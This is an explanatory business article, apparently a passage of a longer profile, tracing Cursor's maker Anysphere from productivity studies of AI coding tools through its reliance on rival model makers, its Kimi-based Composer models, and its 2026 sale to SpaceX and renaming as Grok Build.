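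In the best-known controlled trial, AI slowed programmers down. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open source developers in early 2025 and collected 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, which usually meant Cursor with one of Anthropic's Claude models. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 per cent, which is a good reason to distrust testimonials about how much time it saves.

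The trial was small, and the developers knew their code so well that a tool could add little. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. By contrast, in METR's follow-up with newer tools, whose results were published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both margins of error included no effect. METR also warned that many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the largest savings.

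Two larger studies looked at Cursor specifically, though neither assigned it at random. In a study that Cursor promotes on its website, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39 per cent more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, relative to companies that didn't use it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He, Miller and colleagues, compared about 800 open source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Output rose sharply at first, but the gain soon faded, while the code stayed more complex and set off more automatic warnings. This is some evidence for the shaky foundations Truell described.

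Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI coding tools more generally, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. They found that coding activity rose by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

A formula shows how both can be true. Suppose writing code is a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times faster while the rest stays the same. The whole job becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times faster. If s is 2.8 and the whole job is 1.3 times faster, f is about 0.36. This is a rough illustration, because activity is not the same as speed and 2.8 was the largest increase the researchers found. But if writing code is about a third of the work, even instant code would make the whole job less than 1.6 times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would also have to take over most of the deciding, reviewing and testing, including much of what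 Truell expected to leave to people.

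## Reliance on rival AI companies, Cursor's own models and the sale to SpaceX

While Cursor was growing, most of the models it used belonged to other companies. Anysphere charged users a subscription and paid Anthropic, OpenAI and others for the computing that users' requests required. Anthropic and OpenAI then began selling their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to the same programmers.

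This put Anysphere at a disadvantage on price. Under the pricing it adopted in June 2025, a customer who used the full monthly allowance could cost Anysphere the full subscription price, less any discount it had negotiated. When Anthropic sold the same amount of use through Claude Code, it paid only the cost of running the model, so it could afford to offer more use for the same price.

### Anthropic as supplier and competitor

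Anysphere's employees often described its relationship with Anthropic as "weird", according to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*. One unnamed employee said that Cursor, at one point in its early days, brought in 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Neither company has confirmed this figure. Even a much smaller share would have given both companies a reason to keep working together.

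Before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic's executives privately told Anysphere's leaders that it was more a research effort than a big commercial push. They may have meant it, but by February 2026 Claude Code's annualised revenue was $2.5 billion, compared with about $2 billion for Cursor. Programmers were posting that they had cancelled Cursor and moved to Claude Code.

Anysphere's leaders also worried about losing access to Claude altogether. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another AI coding company, because OpenAI was in talks to buy it, and Windsurf's customers lost access as a result.

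Truell publicly called the relationship with Anthropic a "deep partnership" and "one we're really grateful for". He had little room to say anything else, because so many of his customers were using Claude.

### The meeting of 5 January 2026

On 5 January Truell called a company-wide meeting, which one employee described as an "emergency" meeting. He said Cursor needed to build its own AI model. Staff were to cancel unnecessary meetings and be ready to change teams that week. Afterwards the company compared its prices at length with those of Claude Code and Codex, and executives met the largest customers to reassure them.

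Anysphere released the first Composer in October 2025, before this meeting, although Business Insider's profile places the launch after it. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private investments, supports the October date, putting the launch about six months before the SpaceX deal in April. The meeting made the work already under way on Composer much more urgent.

Anysphere could have remained mainly a reseller. This was the cheapest option, and it let Cursor offer whichever model was best that month, which was one reason programmers liked Cursor. But Anysphere's suppliers would still have set its costs, and any of them could have cut it off.

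Anysphere could also have trained large models alone. According to Fortune (2026), it had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* reported that it was also close to raising another $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation. That isn't much for a company training the largest models, though it is a lot for a four-year-old company. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. At that rate, Anysphere's cash and new funding would have lasted less than four months. Anysphere wouldn't have needed as much computing, since Anthropic also uses its own to serve customers, but it would still have been far behind.

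The remaining choice was a partner that already had the computers. Such a partner would probably have its own AI model to promote, and other model makers might then treat Cursor as a competitor's product. Truell chose this option in April. In the meantime, his company kept improving Composer, which it built on a model that someone else had trained.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had built the model on Kimi 2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and train it further. Users on X identified the base model within a week.

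Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, then confirmed it, but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the finished model and that the rest was Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, one of Truell's co-founders, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the original announcement. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the use was authorised through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI. TechCrunch suggested that Anysphere had kept quiet because of tension between the United States and China over AI.

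Robinson's quarter measures computing. If Moonshot used an amount B to train Kimi and Anysphere used an amount T to train it further, then

B / (B + T) = 1/4, so T = 3B.

Anysphere used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base. In May it released Composer 2.5 and said that more than 85 per cent of that model was its own work. If this is also a share of computing, and the base was the same, Anysphere used at least 5.7 times as much computing as Moonshot, nearly twice as much as it had used on Composer 2 in March.

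Neither number measures how much of the model's ability came from Anysphere. A base model has already learned English, general facts and the main programming languages, and later training builds on that. A company could also raise its share by training wastefully, since computing that improved nothing would still count towards it. The 85 per cent therefore doesn't show that Moonshot's model was only a small part of the finished product, as Business Insider inferred. Comparing Kimi 2.5 and Composer 2 on the same programming tasks would be a better measure of Anysphere's contribution.

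Still, building on Kimi did help with the problem Truell had raised in January. Moonshot can't take back a model that Anysphere has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic can switch off access to Claude. Composer was also cheap and fast, which mattered to customers whose AI bills were rising. But Anysphere depended on someone else to release a good base model, because it lacked the computing power to train one itself.

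### SpaceX's option to buy

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had the computing power. It had acquired a huge data centre called Colossus when it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. But its AI division, soon renamed SpaceXAI, was weak in coding and lost $6.36 billion in 2025.

On 21 April 2026 Truell wrote on X that he was "excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer". He did not mention the larger part of the agreement, which SpaceX announced itself. SpaceX had the right to buy Anysphere later that year for $60 billion in stock, and would pay $10 billion if it did not.

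Reports agree that $1.5 billion of the $10 billion was a termination fee, but they differ on the other $8.5 billion. Business Insider described it as free computing power, PitchBook called it payment for consulting work, and The Decoder quoted the phrase "deferred services fee" from SpaceX's IPO filing. These may all describe one arrangement, in which SpaceX would pay for Anysphere's help with its models by letting Anysphere use Colossus.

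The fee made a purchase likely. Suppose Anysphere was worth V billion dollars to SpaceX. Buying would leave SpaceX better or worse off by V − 60, and walking away would cost it 10. Buying was therefore the better choice whenever

V − 60 > −10, or V > 50.

So SpaceX would have had reason to buy even if it thought $60 billion was too much, as long as it valued the company at more than the $50 billion other investors had been about to pay. This reasoning treats stock, cash and computing as interchangeable, and they aren't quite. But Fortune (2026) also judged in early June that the cost of cancelling made the purchase highly likely.

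PitchBook had expected SpaceX's decision on whether to buy Anysphere to depend on whether the two companies could train a coding model as good as those behind Claude Code and Codex. SpaceX announced that it would buy Anysphere on 16 June, days after its shares began trading and three weeks before the first jointly built model came out. SpaceX may have seen good results internally, since Musk had already said that Grok improved after training on "a lot" of Cursor data.

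### Truell's earlier talk of independence

The April announcement surprised many of Truell's employees because he had talked about building Cursor for the long term. A former employee said Truell would dismiss talk of an acquisition by saying, "It's a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making." Ali Partovi, an early investor, said after the April deal that Truell was among the founders least inclined to sell, though Partovi had no inside knowledge of the deal.

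The Next Web wrote that Cursor "never needed to sell", which is true in the sense that it had cash, growing revenue and investors ready to provide more money. But those investors could not provide a data centre the size of Colossus. Under the April terms, Anysphere would also have received $10 billion in money or services if SpaceX had declined to buy it, more than three times its total assets. Truell may have hoped to stay independent on those terms, but he had given SpaceX the right to decide.

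When SpaceX used that right, Truell said he was "excited to join forces" and that the companies had "lots to do together" (Combs, 2026, *Cursor CEO 'excited to join forces' with SpaceX*). He doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he changed his mind, if he did. The most likely reason is that training competitive models cost far more than he had expected when he made his earlier remarks.

### What SpaceX paid

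The sale closed on 14 August 2026, making Anysphere a SpaceX subsidiary. Each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares. Paying in stock was almost necessary. SpaceX (2026) reported $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents on 30 September, after its public share sale, up from less than half that at the end of 2025.

For what is commonly called a $60 billion deal, SpaceX's accounts show a purchase price of $42.5 billion and another $23.4 billion in share awards to staff (Ehsan, 2026, *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*). American accounting rules separate what a buyer pays for a company from what it pays employees for work they have yet to do. Suppose an engineer was due to receive 400 shares over four years and had worked for one year when the sale closed. Roughly speaking, the 100 shares already earned count towards the purchase price. The other 300 are pay,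 and SpaceX records their cost over the next three years as the engineer earns them.

The two amounts add up to $65.9 billion. The extra $5.9 billion may come from a difference in share prices, because the $60 billion was based on the average price over the seven trading days before the closing, while accountants normally use the price on the closing day. SpaceX may also have granted new awards to persuade people to stay. Truell had put the number of employees at 700 in June, so the awards for future work average about $33 million per employee, though the founders and early employees presumably hold much more and recent recruits much less.

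Ehsan also reported that Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the closing and 30 September. Counting both the first and last day, that is 48 days, so the annual rate was

$608 million ÷ 48 × 365 ≈ $4.6 billion.

Cursor's annualised revenue was about $2 billion in February. Bloomberg reported $3 billion in May, and by June Forbes put it at $4 billion, double the figure three months earlier. Growth to $4.6 billion by late summer is still fast for a company of this size, but much slower than in the spring. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures were press reports of a current rate, while the last comes from revenue in SpaceX's accounts, which may exclude sales between Cursor and the rest of SpaceX.

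Cursor made up only about 8 per cent of the AI division's $7.6 billion of revenue that quarter. The division's revenue had grown by 830 per cent in a year. Ehsan pointed out that the acquisition inflated this figure, but without Cursor the increase would still have been about 755 per cent. Much of the division's other revenue probably came from renting out computers. The Next Web reported that SpaceX had agreed to lease computing capacity worth roughly $26 billion a year to Anthropic and Google.

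Those leases also raise a question about the reason for the sale, because Cursor wanted SpaceX's computers and SpaceX had promised a large part of them to Cursor's competitors. Both leases allow termination with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the capacity back, but it would lose the income.

### Jointly built models

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5, their first jointly trained model, on 8 July. Constantin (2026), citing a report of an internal memo, wrote in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that they had delayed the release by a few days to make the model more efficient. The memo compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only "in some respects".

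Musk was less cautious, describing Grok 4.5 in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". The company's own chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several tests. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quotes Cursor as calling Grok 4.5 its first model built for more than software engineering.

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index that combines nine tests. On 14 August, the day the sale closed, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He may have been thinking of customers and revenue as well as test scores, and as the new owner he had a reason to make the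 task sound urgent.

The main benefit for Anysphere was supposed to be lower costs. Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, and offer them to customers at lower prices. This would deal with the reseller's problem, since Cursor doesn't have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for requests that go to Grok or Composer.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

The sale to SpaceX made Cursor's reliance on rival AI companies a bigger problem. In late August OpenAI said it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It cited a lack of trust, accusing other Musk companies, including X and xAI, of having broken contracts in the past, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been feuding for years. OpenAI's startup fund had led Anysphere's seed round in 2023.

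As in Windsurf's case, a model maker moved to cut off a coding company because a competing AI company had bought it or planned to. Anysphere's leaders had spent the winter worrying that Anthropic would do this to them, but OpenAI did it instead, and only after they had sold to Musk. Anthropic kept supplying Claude. It rents a large amount of computing power from SpaceX, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms.

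OpenAI set the cut-off for 12 November. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI then reportedly extended access without a new end date, and its models were still available in early December. SpaceX hasn't confirmed the extension, so customers who rely on OpenAI's models don't know how long they will have access.

### Grok Build and Truell's present post

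SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. xAI had used that name since May for its own coding agent, which it launched to catch up with Claude Code, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). That agent ran in a terminal, a window for typed commands. It looks the same but now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it.

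The Grok Build account on X announced that "we also rewrote it from scratch" and that the result was three to ten times faster. But SpaceXSI, as the AI division was by then called, said that "the core app experience is unchanged". The claim of a complete rewrite probably refers to the window for managing agents, which SpaceXSI says is now three times more responsive. Prices, the code editor and the choice of other companies' models stayed the same. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from Slack or GitHub have to type @Build instead of @Cursor.

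Truell said the company was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models. He has a commercial reason to do so, since many programmers chose Cursor because it didn't favour any one model maker. But SpaceX has a reason to steer them towards Grok, which costs it less and which it wants to succeed. Even if SpaceX lets Truell keep offering competitors' models, he can offer only those the competitors agree to sell him.

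Ehsan gave Truell's new title as senior vice president of AI software at SpaceXSI. Neither SpaceX nor Truell appears to have announced it, and some reference pages still list him as Anysphere's chief executive. He could hold both titles, because Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary. But Cursor's team now works inside SpaceXSI, so the newer title probably describes his job better.
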